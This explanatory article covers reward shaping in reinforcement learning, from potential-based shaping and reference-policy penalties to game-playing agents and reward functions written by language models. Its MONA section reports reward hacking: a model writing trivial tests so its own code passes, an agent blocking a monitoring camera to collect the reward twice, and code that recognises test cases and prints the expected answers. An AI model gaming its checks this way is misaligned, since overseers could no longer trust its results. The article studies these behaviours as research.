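To test what the agents had learned, Knox and Stone took those that reliably reached the goal and blocked the best path just before it. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way. With γ = 0.9, 1 of 14 did, and with lower values none did. When started from each of ten cells off the usual path, 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal every time. Agents with different discount factors may also have seen different parts of the grid in training, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the blocked-path test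 is direct evidence that agents with a short horizon learn the route, while agents with a long one can learn to reach the goal even when that route is closed.

### Rewards for choosing as the designer would

A designer can also reward imitation explicitly, by penalising the agent when its choices differ from those of a reference policy, π_D. This policy gives the probability that the designer would choose each action, and the designer may estimate it from recordings of people doing the task.

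A common form of the penalty for taking action a is β × log(π(a)/π_D(a)), where π(a) is the agent's own probability of choosing a, and β sets the strength. The penalty is positive for actions that the agent chooses more often than the designer would. For actions it chooses less often, the penalty is negative and so works as a bonus. Averaged over the agent's choices, it is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If Q(a) is the return from action a, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

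Σ π(a) × [Q(a) − β log(π(a)/π_D(a))].

To find it, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from action A to action B. At the best policy this makes no difference to the total, so

Q(B) − β log(π(B)/π_D(B)) − β = Q(A) − β log(π(A)/π_D(A)) − β.

The extra β on each side appears because the move also changes the probability inside the logarithm. It cancels, and rearranging gives

π(B)/π(A) = π_D(B)/π_D(A) × exp((Q(B) − Q(A))/β).

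This holds for every pair of actions, so π(a) is proportional to π_D(a) × exp(Q(a)/β). The agent's odds of choosing one action over another are the designer's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on how much better one action is than the other.

Suppose the designer chooses A 90 percent of the time, and B is worth 1 more than A. At β = 1, the odds of B against A are (1/9) × e, or about 0.30, so the agent chooses B 23 percent of the time. At β = 0.2, e⁵, or about 148, replaces e, and the agent chooses B 94 percent of the time. The two actions are equally likely at about β = 0.46.

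If the designer would choose B only once in a thousand times, the agent prefers B only when β is below 0.14. If the designer would never choose B, the agent never will either, however good B is. The designer rarely or never chooses a method they have overlooked, so this penalty most restricts the discoveries that would be most useful. In the maze, the shortcut is worth 0.22 more than the designer's route. The agent prefers the shortcut for β below 0.10 if the designer would enter it one time in ten, but only for β below 0.03 if the designer would enter it one time in a thousand.

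These figures assume that the paths differ in a single choice. A method that requires several unusual choices is penalized for each one.

With the penalty, the agent gradually takes the better route less often as β rises, whereas the checkpoint rewards make its preference jump from one route to the other. A few successful shortcuts in the training records may therefore mean that β is too high.

### Training that ends too early

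Even with a safe shaping reward, a long horizon and no penalty for being different, the agent has to try the shortcut before it can prefer it. For example, a Q-learning agent might use the earlier potentials of 0.1 to 0.5 and set each estimate equal to its target when it updates. If it happens to take the designer's route first, its estimate for that direction rises to 0.09, while its estimate for the shortcut stays at 0.

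From then on, the agent enters the shortcut only when it acts at random. With ε = 0.1 and two directions, this happens in 5 percent of episodes. The agent needs three visits to learn to prefer the shortcut, because the value of the exit moves back one step per visit. The chance that it still prefers the designer's route is 54 percent after 50 more episodes and about 0.2 percent after 200.

Without the potentials, the agent would at first have no reason to prefer either direction. It would try the shortcut about half the time and usually settle on it within ten episodes. Shaping delays the better solution here because it leads the agent to the adequate one so quickly. In a larger maze, an agent without shaping might find neither, so the designer can't conclude that leaving shaping out would have been better.

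Wiewiora showed that a potential acts like a set of starting values, which explains the delay. An agent that stops learning early still relies on its starting values, which are the designer's opinion, wherever it has little experience. Fading out the shaping reward doesn't help if the agent has already stopped exploring, because it knows a route worth 0.59 and none of its estimates give it a reason to look for a better one.

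Many learning algorithms strengthen this tendency by updating mainly the states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone compared such an algorithm with one that updated every state equally, using human trainers and γ = 0.99 for both. The agents with local updates first reached the goal after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 for the others. Knox and Stone suspect that frequent approval raised the estimated values of familiar cells, which drew the agent back to them, while the cells near the goal often kept their initial value of zero. The trainers couldn't correct this because they could only rate what the agent did.

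### Does potential-based shaping solve the problem?

Careless rewards are only part of the reason agents imitate their designers. Designers can use potential-based shaping to repair the damage from checkpoints that give too much reward, since its guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong, as Müller and Kudenko point out.

But the guarantee applies to complete returns, which a learner with a short horizon doesn't use. Single steps around a loop may still give a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma notes, and if the learner's horizon ends halfway round, it counts the gains but not the losses.

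The theorem doesn't cover the penalty for departing from a reference policy either, since that penalty depends on the agent's own probabilities and not only on the states it passes through. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning can take, so it gives no guarantee if training ends too early.

Designers also have a practical reason not to rely on it. Lee and colleagues report that methods that guarantee policy invariance often do worse on the task than training on the designer's plain reward alone. They argue that invariance is the wrong aim, because it only ensures that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, while designers want to improve the policy the agent learns.

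A perfect potential does not guarantee good learning either, as PPO's unreliable results in the market game of *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* showed.

Potential-based shaping is still the best protection when the extra reward must stay throughout training. The designer then has to check separately that the learner looks far enough ahead and keeps exploring after its first success.

### When imitation is the aim

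Sometimes the designer's method matters in itself. A driver may want a car to keep to a certain lane and speed, even if driving differently would get there sooner. *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) introduces SHAIL, an algorithm for such cases. It looks for the policy with the most shaping reward among those that match a teacher's demonstrations almost as well as possible. The shaping reward might penalize collisions, while the teacher demonstrates the rest. If the two conflict, SHAIL follows the demonstrations.

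The shaping reward helps by ruling out candidate policies that earn less of it than the teacher does. Suppose there are a million candidates and the learner sees 100 demonstrations. By their theorem, with 95 percent confidence, the learned policy has at most a 17 percent chance of differing from the teacher's anywhere in a new run. If the shaping reward rules out all but a thousand candidates, that limit falls to 10 percent. A misleading shaping reward rules out fewer candidates, but the limit is never higher than it would be with no shaping reward.

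Another reason for imitation is safety. An agent that finds methods its designer has not thought of may find harmful ones, particularly if the task reward is itself flawed. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training future AI systems so that they learn only plans that make sense to a human overseer. The method optimises each action for its immediate reward alone, but adds the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later to that reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe this addition as a kind of reward shaping. The same combination makes the agent in the maze follow the checkpoints, but MONA uses it on purpose.

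One test of MONA used a language model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, regardless of how much they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. With MONA, the model received no credit at the first step for easy success at the second. It earned less reward in training but wrote better code, according to a separate set of thorough tests.

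A grid-world experiment shows the role of the horizon. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1, and the episode ends once a camera has seen this. If the agent first blocks the camera with one of the two boxes, it can push both in and collect the reward twice. An agent that looked one step ahead and otherwise followed the overseer's estimates pushed in one box, as intended, while an agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

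This is the trade-off in Sun and colleagues' theorem, but with the opposite aim. A less accurate guess calls for a longer horizon, which lets the agent find what the designer did not foresee. Blocking the camera and taking the shortcut are both series of steps that bring a benefit only at the end and look pointless to someone who doesn't know the plan. A learner can't tell from the reward which of the two the designer would welcome.

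For the same reason, the overseer must judge a plan by whether it seems good, not by how it turns out. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues let another copy of the model continue the task and calculated the approval from the results, and the cheating came back. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

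In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of MONA, which is that they think it would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. An agent trained with MONA may still outperform people, since it is often easier to recognise a good step than to come up with one. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so there is little reason to give up such moves there. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for tasks where the outcome is hard to measure and a mistake could be serious. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they considered the possible harm still limited and thought developers should first try closer monitoring.

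## What evidence is there that hand-picked rewards limit agents to human methods?

Testing whether an auxiliary reward limits an agent requires two agents with the same learning algorithm, planning horizon and amount of training, only one of which receives the reward. If the reward makes an agent imitate its designer, the agent that receives it should end up using the designer's method, while the other should find a different method that scores better on the task. Both results are needed, because a lower score alone could come from reward hacking, and a familiar method may be the best one.

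The training also has to be long enough for an agent with only a sparse reward to catch up. An agent that beats people may still be using human methods, only faster and more accurately than people do.

### Taking pieces or winning

Textbooks tell designers to reward a chess program for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre. If a win earns 1 and each capture earns 0.1, the program gets more reward for losing with twelve captures (1.2) than for winning with one (1.1). The usual advice is to put knowledge about captures into the program's initial policy or value estimates instead. But this is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result.

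Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the 1950s, is an early case. It learned by playing against itself and adjusting the weights in a formula that scored positions. Samuel fixed the weight of the most important term, the piece advantage, which compared the two sides' pieces and counted kings for more. The program received no reward for winning, so in effect its goal was to get ahead in pieces, which usually leads to a win.

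Fairly good amateurs found Samuel's program tricky but beatable. During long periods of self-play it sometimes got worse, and Samuel had to reset its largest adjustable weight to zero to get it improving again. This was possibly because nothing tied its scores to the results of games, so they could become consistent with each other without predicting who would win. But without an otherwise identical program that learned from wins, we can't tell how much the piece-advantage term limited it.

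In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned from a reward for winning alone. The first version started with almost no knowledge of backgammon strategy, yet after 300,000 games against itself it played about as well as the best earlier programs. Later versions, which also received expert-designed descriptions of the board, played some openings differently from the best human players, who then adopted the program's moves. This is good evidence that an agent rewarded only for winning can go beyond human methods. It doesn't show that a reward for intermediate achievements would have prevented this, because Tesauro's results don't include a version trained with such a reward for comparison.

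### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone is very sparse. At the start of the project, the team therefore wrote a list of rewards for things that players generally consider good or bad. These are some of them:

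| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 |
| Hero dies | −1 |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

The program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that fell by 40 percent every ten minutes of game time, because heroes earn far more late in the game. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes was therefore worth about 1.3. The program also subtracted the opposing team's average reward. As training went on, teammates shared more of their rewards with each other.

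Berner and colleagues based their list of rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged does not apply. For example, a hero that gains gold and then loses it keeps the reward for gaining it.

The planning horizon made these rewards matter even more. In the smaller experiments it was 180 seconds, so a win ten minutes away counted for about 3.6 percent of its value, or 0.18. Landing the killing blow on one of the game's minor creatures gave about 0.4 in total, including gold and experience, which the time factor reduced to 0.14 after 20 minutes. At that point, for a hero that kept its own rewards, a win ten minutes away was worth little more than one such kill.

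The team also trained an agent on winning and losing alone. It learned much more slowly than one trained with the full list of rewards, and reached a skill rating of 155. On this scale, random play is 0, a simple hand-written program is about 100, and the agent that beat the champions is 254. A difference of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80 percent of games. After watching the games of the agent trained on winning and losing alone, the team thought it was weaker in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

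This experiment also lengthened the horizon, from 180 seconds to one hour, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward. The change was hard to avoid because, with the shorter horizon, a win 30 minutes away would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of its value. The run was also small, so its rating of 155 can't be compared fairly with the 254 that the main agent reached after ten months. The experiment shows that the hand-written rewards sped up early learning, but not which agent would have been better in the end.

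OpenAI Five's style of play in Dota 2 was only partly human. It concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as people do, but it used resources more readily than they do and was more willing to attack with a badly wounded hero. Berner and colleagues think the hand-written rewards probably influenced this style, but did not test this.

One of the rewards pushed the agent towards a human convention. People usually divide their heroes among the three lanes that connect the bases, but the agents had begun to move as a group of five along one lane. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The team therefore assigned each hero to randomly chosen lanes and penalised it for leaving them. Early in the game the penalty was 0.15 per second, so 33 seconds in the wrong lane cancelled out the reward for a win. In a later test, the lane assignments brought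 little benefit, and the final agent still moved heroes around the map much more often than people do.

The clearest sign that the hand-written rewards could keep training from finding a better policy came by accident. While looking into a software problem, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the changed agent won about 55 percent of its games. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement. This is evidence that the shaped reward didn't fully match winning, but it doesn't show that the better policy played any less like a human.

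Fixed rules, rather than the learned policy, chose which items the heroes bought and the order in which they improved their abilities, so even an agent trained only on winning would have kept some of its designers' methods. Berner and colleagues think the agent could have become stronger without these rules.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) rewarded their agent, AlphaStar, for following human strategies. Its task reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

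They did this because they expected ordinary exploration to fail. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so it learns to avoid them. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to carry out a precise plan over thousands of steps before seeing any benefit.

AlphaStar therefore used human games in several ways:

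- It first learned to predict people's actions from 971,000 recorded games.
- During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of this first policy.
- In some games it received a strategy taken from a human game, including the first 20 units and buildings, and earned more reward the more closely it followed that strategy. Each type of reward for this was active a quarter of the time.

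A penalty of this kind can keep an agent from using methods its designer would rarely choose. The strategy rewards are less restrictive than a single set of checkpoints because they come from many players with different plans. Some agents also trained without an assigned strategy and could choose their own.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each kind of human data contributed by training agents on one map with one pairing of the game's three races. The table gives the agents' Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three quarters of games. Each row from the third onward adds something to the agent in the row above.

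| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| With human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data scored well below the game's built-in elite computer opponent, which was rated 603. Reinforcement learning raised the imitation policy's rating by only 84 points, and adding the penalty that kept the agent close to human play raised it by another 380. With this amount of training, staying near human methods made the agent much stronger.

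The last step comes closest to testing a reward for imitation, and it added 140 points. But it also added a description of the strategy the agent was supposed to follow to the agent's input, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the description. The experiment also compared ratings rather than methods, and it stopped after ten billion steps, so an agent without human data might have caught up later.

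After 44 days of training, the full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of human players, while the agent that only imitated people ranked above 84 percent. The reward for following human strategies therefore didn't limit AlphaStar to the skill of the players it had copied. The one sign that the reward limited its methods is that AlphaStar didn't seem to use its ability to select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to what AlphaStar had learned from people. They did not test that explanation, and the initial imitation could be responsible as easily as the later rewards.

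### Drone racing

In drone racing, a small aircraft has to fly through a series of gates in the shortest possible time. The usual approach is to calculate a fast flight path in advance and then have a controller follow it. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, trained agents with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on two different rewards. One penalised the agent for departing from a calculated path, including the planned speed and timing. The other was

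(previous distance to the next gate) − (current distance) − 0.01 × (speed of rotation),

with an extra 10 for finishing and a penalty of 10 for a crash.

The second reward also contains knowledge of the task, but it lets the agent choose its own path. Without discounting, a drone that flies to the centre of a gate from 10 metres away earns 10 in distance reward, whether it flies straight or in a curve. Discounting makes a faster approach worth more.

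Both agents flew well in the simple simulator for which the path had been calculated. The agent that followed the path took about 4.9 seconds per lap, as fast as the plan allowed. It failed in a more realistic simulator, where the agent rewarded for progress still passed all the gates quickly. The agent rewarded for progress had learned to fly closer to the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

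This comparison comes closest to the standard because both agents used the same learning algorithm, and Song and colleagues examined the flight paths as well as the results. The prescribed method worked only while the designer's assumptions were correct. Knox and Stone had found something similar when they blocked the usual path of agents trained by people. But the drone's path came from an optimisation program, not from a person, and neither agent had a sparse reward. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rewarding any particular method is risky than that human methods limit agents.

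Song and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward for progress and raced it against three champion pilots. It beat all three, flying a shorter path than theirs, closer to the edges of the gates. This is a clear case of a shaped reward leading to a method that differs from the experts'. The agent had more accurate information about its position and reacted faster, which probably made the tighter path possible. A pilot without these advantages might be right to leave more room.

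### Recent comparisons at equal budgets

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare frequent rewards with a success signal using the same learner. They are smaller than the Dota and StarCraft projects but deserve more weight here because fewer other things differ between the agents.

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. In one version, the reward depended on the direction and size of each turn, while in the other, each step gave −1. Both gave 100 for reaching the target. Over five runs of each version, the agents with the simpler reward learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end of training.

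*WoVR* (2026) found the same pattern when it improved an existing robot policy inside a learned simulator. Compared with a success-or-failure signal, ratings of the robot's progress sped up learning at first but led to similar final results. The ratings came from a vision-language model, so they were not hand-picked. They also made collecting experience about three times slower, so learning that was faster per step was not necessarily faster per hour.

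In other experiments, the sparse reward did worse. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks and found that on some of them PPO learned well with a shaped reward but failed with a reward given only at the end. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) used two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target. Training an existing method on the distance to the target instead of on success shrank the gap between it and the paper's new method by a factor of 3.6. The evaluation used the original success reward and eight runs, so performance on the task itself improved, not only the shaped reward.

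The frequent reward did not lead to a worse final score in any of these four experiments. In two of them its advantage disappeared with more training, and in the other two the sparse reward was too hard to learn from in the training available. Vasan and colleagues' experiment with a two-joint arm is still the best evidence that a frequent reward can lead to a worse final policy, though the conditions it compared also differed in when episodes ended.

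These results count against the idea that hand-picked rewards usually limit an agent, but they are a weak test of whether agents imitate the designer. There may be few ways to reach for a target or turn a crystal that the designer overlooked. The four comparisons also measure how well the agents performed, not whether they solved the task in different ways.

*Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) examined the methods robot hands used. It guided several hands with a model that predicts how people move, together with a sparse task reward. All the hands completed the task, but those shaped more like a human hand moved in a more human way. The robot's body therefore affected how closely it copied people, even though the guidance rewarded human motion. Two older methods that also learn from recorded movements failed with the sparse reward alone, so the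 guidance may have been worth some loss of freedom. Testing whether a hand could have found a better grip without the guidance would require an agent that learned the task by itself.

The designer's ideas may still influence an agent trained with a pure success reward. *Support2Sim* (2026) compares rewards for moving objects with a robot arm, changing only the reward and training every agent for about three million steps. The sparse reward is 1 for success at the last step and 0 otherwise. But in both versions, 15 percent of training episodes begin with the hand above the grasp point, another 15 percent with the object already in its grip, and 10 percent with the object held above the goal. These starting positions make early success more likely, but they also expose the agent to the designer's method of grasping, lifting and releasing. The agent then has less reason to discover pushing,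 even if pushing the object to the goal would work.

A more direct test would use a task like the maze with the shortcut, where the better solution is known but hard to find, and reward progress towards the worse one. The experimenter could train one group of agents with this reward and one without it until some agents in the second group find the better solution, then count how many in each group use it. The large game projects do not allow such a test, because nobody knows the best way to play Dota or StarCraft.

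## Can automated search choose rewards better than people do?

People wrote most of the rewards described so far. A program can instead try many rewards, train an agent on each and keep the one whose agent does best. Rewards found this way have beaten hand-written ones on some tasks. But the program needs a score to compare the agents, and agents can earn a high score in ways that nobody wanted.

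### Trial and error

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents by reinforcement learning. Eight of the research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of things like speed and collisions, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the sum until they were satisfied.

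At least 13 of the 19 papers included shaping rewards, for example for staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. A racing game provides a clear case of imitation of the designer. The team working with it noted that its cars took poor lines partly because the reward encouraged them to always try to stay in the middle of the track.

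Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine of the rewards. Seven gave a higher return for driving halfway and crashing than for staying parked. The other two gave a lower return for crashing, but driving could still have a higher average return than staying parked even with far too many crashes. Suppose a completed trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns −50, and staying parked returns 0. Five completed trips then make up for one crash, so if trips are 10 km long, driving has the higher average return as long as the car crashes less than once every 55 km. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, this would be true at up to about 2,000 times the crash rate roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

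Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may use it to adjust a shaping reward that is separate from the task reward, because this changes only how the agent learns. A designer may also correct the task reward after an agent's behaviour shows that the original definition of success was incomplete.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Trial and error usually tests rewards with a single learning algorithm, so the winning reward may work only with that algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry.

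Each reward in this experiment is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task reward is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the rewards that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each, ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again.

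They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, tau was 0.07, so a reward that beat another at γ = 0.99 also beat it at γ = 0.8 only slightly more than half the time. In the other three comparisons, tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

With only ten agents per reward, some of this disagreement is noise. But for some of the rewards, Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents at each setting and confirmed large differences. With one reward, agents averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

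Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning, all but one of them students, then had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone, yet 97 percent of the participants added shaping. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some grid layouts. Most participants wrote rewards by ranking states. One gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

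Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retested all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. In 15 cases, an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. This is a lenient criterion for overfitting, because an earlier reward has to win with only one of the three algorithms, whether or not the participant used that algorithm. But some of the differences were huge. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with a version of DQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

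### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that the agent learns from and the score by which the designer judges the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating the choice, states the resulting reward design problem as a formula. In slightly different notation, it is to find

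the training reward R′ with the highest E[J(A(R′))],

where A(R′) is the policy that a particular learner A reaches by training on R′, and J is the designer's score for that policy.

The best reward R′ can differ from the designer's score J. In the Hungry Thirsty environment, Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through rewards with values from a fixed list. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. The designer's score ignores thirst, but this reward gives a hungry agent slightly more once it has drunk, and drinking lets it eat. It also gives a well-fed agent more when it is thirsty than when it isn't, which few people would think of writing.

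A perfect learner with unlimited time would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's score, since it could maximise that score directly. Real learners have a limited horizon and limited experience, and a different reward can partly make up for these limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve an agent's performance for this reason. Bratman, Singh and colleagues treat limited computing resources the same way in *Strong Mitigation*.

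The formula includes the learner A, so a different learner may need a different reward. By this definition, a reward that suits only one algorithm may be the right choice for that algorithm. It causes trouble when the designer switches algorithms or uses the fitted reward to compare them.

Exhaustive search soon takes too much computation because it requires training an agent for every candidate reward. In 2010, one group evolved small reward programs, while Sorg and colleagues used gradients to improve an agent's reward as it acted. Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh (2018) trained an intrinsic reward alongside the policy. Later networks learned to set the weight of a novelty bonus in a somewhat similar way. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, searches over programs were flexible but needed many evaluations, while more structured methods needed a fixed family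 of rewards or access to the agent's learning process.

### Language models that write rewards

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a language model write the reward as a short program. The loop works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes several reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each of them.
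3. The program keeps the reward whose agent has the best task score.
4. The language model receives that score and a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. It writes new versions, and the loop starts again.

In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the model wrote eight rewards that all ran without errors. After a million steps of training, the best agent pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts and the worst never pressed it. Eureka kept the reward that had trained the best agent and asked the model to revise it.

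Later methods each change part of the loop. REvolve keeps a population of rewards instead of a single winner, and in its original form ranks them by people's preferences between videos of the agents. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward gives higher returns to recorded successes than to recorded failures. RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model's ratings of frames from a video of each agent.

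### How well do these methods work?

The published results are hard to compare because each team tested its method with different tasks, language models and learning algorithms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, therefore introduced a benchmark, BIRD. The paper tested six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, using the same language model throughout and the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, in five rounds of eight, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

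REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it on the fourth. None of the other methods consistently outperformed another. CARD did worse overall, but by less than one might expect given that it had about a tenth as much training.

The experimenters then tested 30 design choices separately, by switching each one on in up to three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most from its own training reward, instead of the last version;
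- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- using success at the task to rank the rewards;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

With 30 tests, one of these may well be a false positive. Giving feedback on each part of the reward, a central feature of Eureka, had no clear benefit, and neither did keeping a larger population of rewards.

When Eureka had a budget of 16 rewards, writing all 16 at once worked about as well on seven of ten tasks as revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on three of the harder tasks. The later rounds mostly adjusted the weights in a sum, which may explain why they brought less and less improvement.

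The searches did not gradually bring the rewards closer to the hand-written one that came with each environment. The experimenters measured this distance with a method that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task and rose in 10. The distance was also almost unrelated to how well the agents performed. This fits the reward design problem, in which a reward only has to produce a good agent.

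The experimenters also tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tested 24 combinations on four tasks and stopped at one that raised the average success rate by 21 percentage points. A version of it that ranked rewards by each environment's own measure instead of by video came first in the overall comparison, and the original came second. Both kept their ranks when the experimenters excluded the tasks used for development.

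### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the experimenters watched 257 video clips of the trained agents without knowing which method had trained each agent. They judged whether the agent had completed the task. For most clips, they also rated how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done.

The clearest problem appeared on HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the maximum under the reference reward supplied with the environment. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, and the robots flailed wildly as they moved. To test whether training was the cause, the experimenters wrote simple control programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place. These programs earned similar rewards, so the problem was in the reference reward.

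An agent that imitates its designer misses methods the designer had not thought of. The opposite failure occurred on HumanoidBench, where the agents found such methods but the measure of success left out things that people take for granted about walking. A more thorough search makes this second failure more likely, because it is better at finding behavior that the measure fails to rule out.

The raters judged naturalness against their own expectations, so even a brilliant shortcut would have received a low rating. On HumanoidBench, however, they mostly thought the robots weren't walking or crawling at all. On another task, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch earned a good reference reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

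The study had only two raters, both involved in the research, so it can't show how common such failures are. It also doesn't show that people would have written safer rewards, since agents trained on a hand-written reward could have exploited the same measure.

Replacing the measure with a model that watches the videos doesn't solve the problem yet. A camera may not show how hard a robot is pressing. The vision-language model's ratings were also furthest from the benchmark score for the best agents, where telling good from very good matters most in a search. Müller and Kudenko's experiments suggest that such judgements do less harm as potentials than as plain rewards, but this doesn't help when a search uses them to pick the winner.

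### How generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026) examined the rewards themselves. It used PPO and a small language model, mostly on MiniGrid tasks where the agent must find keys, open doors and reach a goal.

Reward flooding, the most damaging type of failure, occurs when small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for completing the task. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent trained on it learned to go in circles, like the agent on the simulated bicycle, and reached the goal in only about 5 percent of episodes.

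The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment, such as by confusing the numbers for "turn left" and "pick up". These errors disappeared when the instructions fully described every action and data field. More rarely, the shaping was too weak to have any effect.

The proposed repair is to debug the reward like a program. After a short training run of 500 episodes, automatic checks flag warning signs, such as a high reward with few successes. The language model receives the warnings and revises the reward up to three times. The table shows success rates averaged over ten runs.

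| Task | Task reward only | First generated reward | After revision | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the language model's revised rewards did far better than the hand-written one, though results varied widely between runs. On DoorKey, the hand-written reward did slightly better. On LavaGap and FourRooms, adding no auxiliary reward worked best. The comparison favours the language model somewhat, because it saw the results of test runs and wrote a new reward for each run, while the hand-written reward stayed the same.

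Revision is also less valuable than the table suggests. The model received a list of common mistakes when it revised a reward but not when it wrote the first one. In a stricter test, the models had the list and the full description of the environment from the start. Revision then changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points across three language models and two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model in advance what to avoid.

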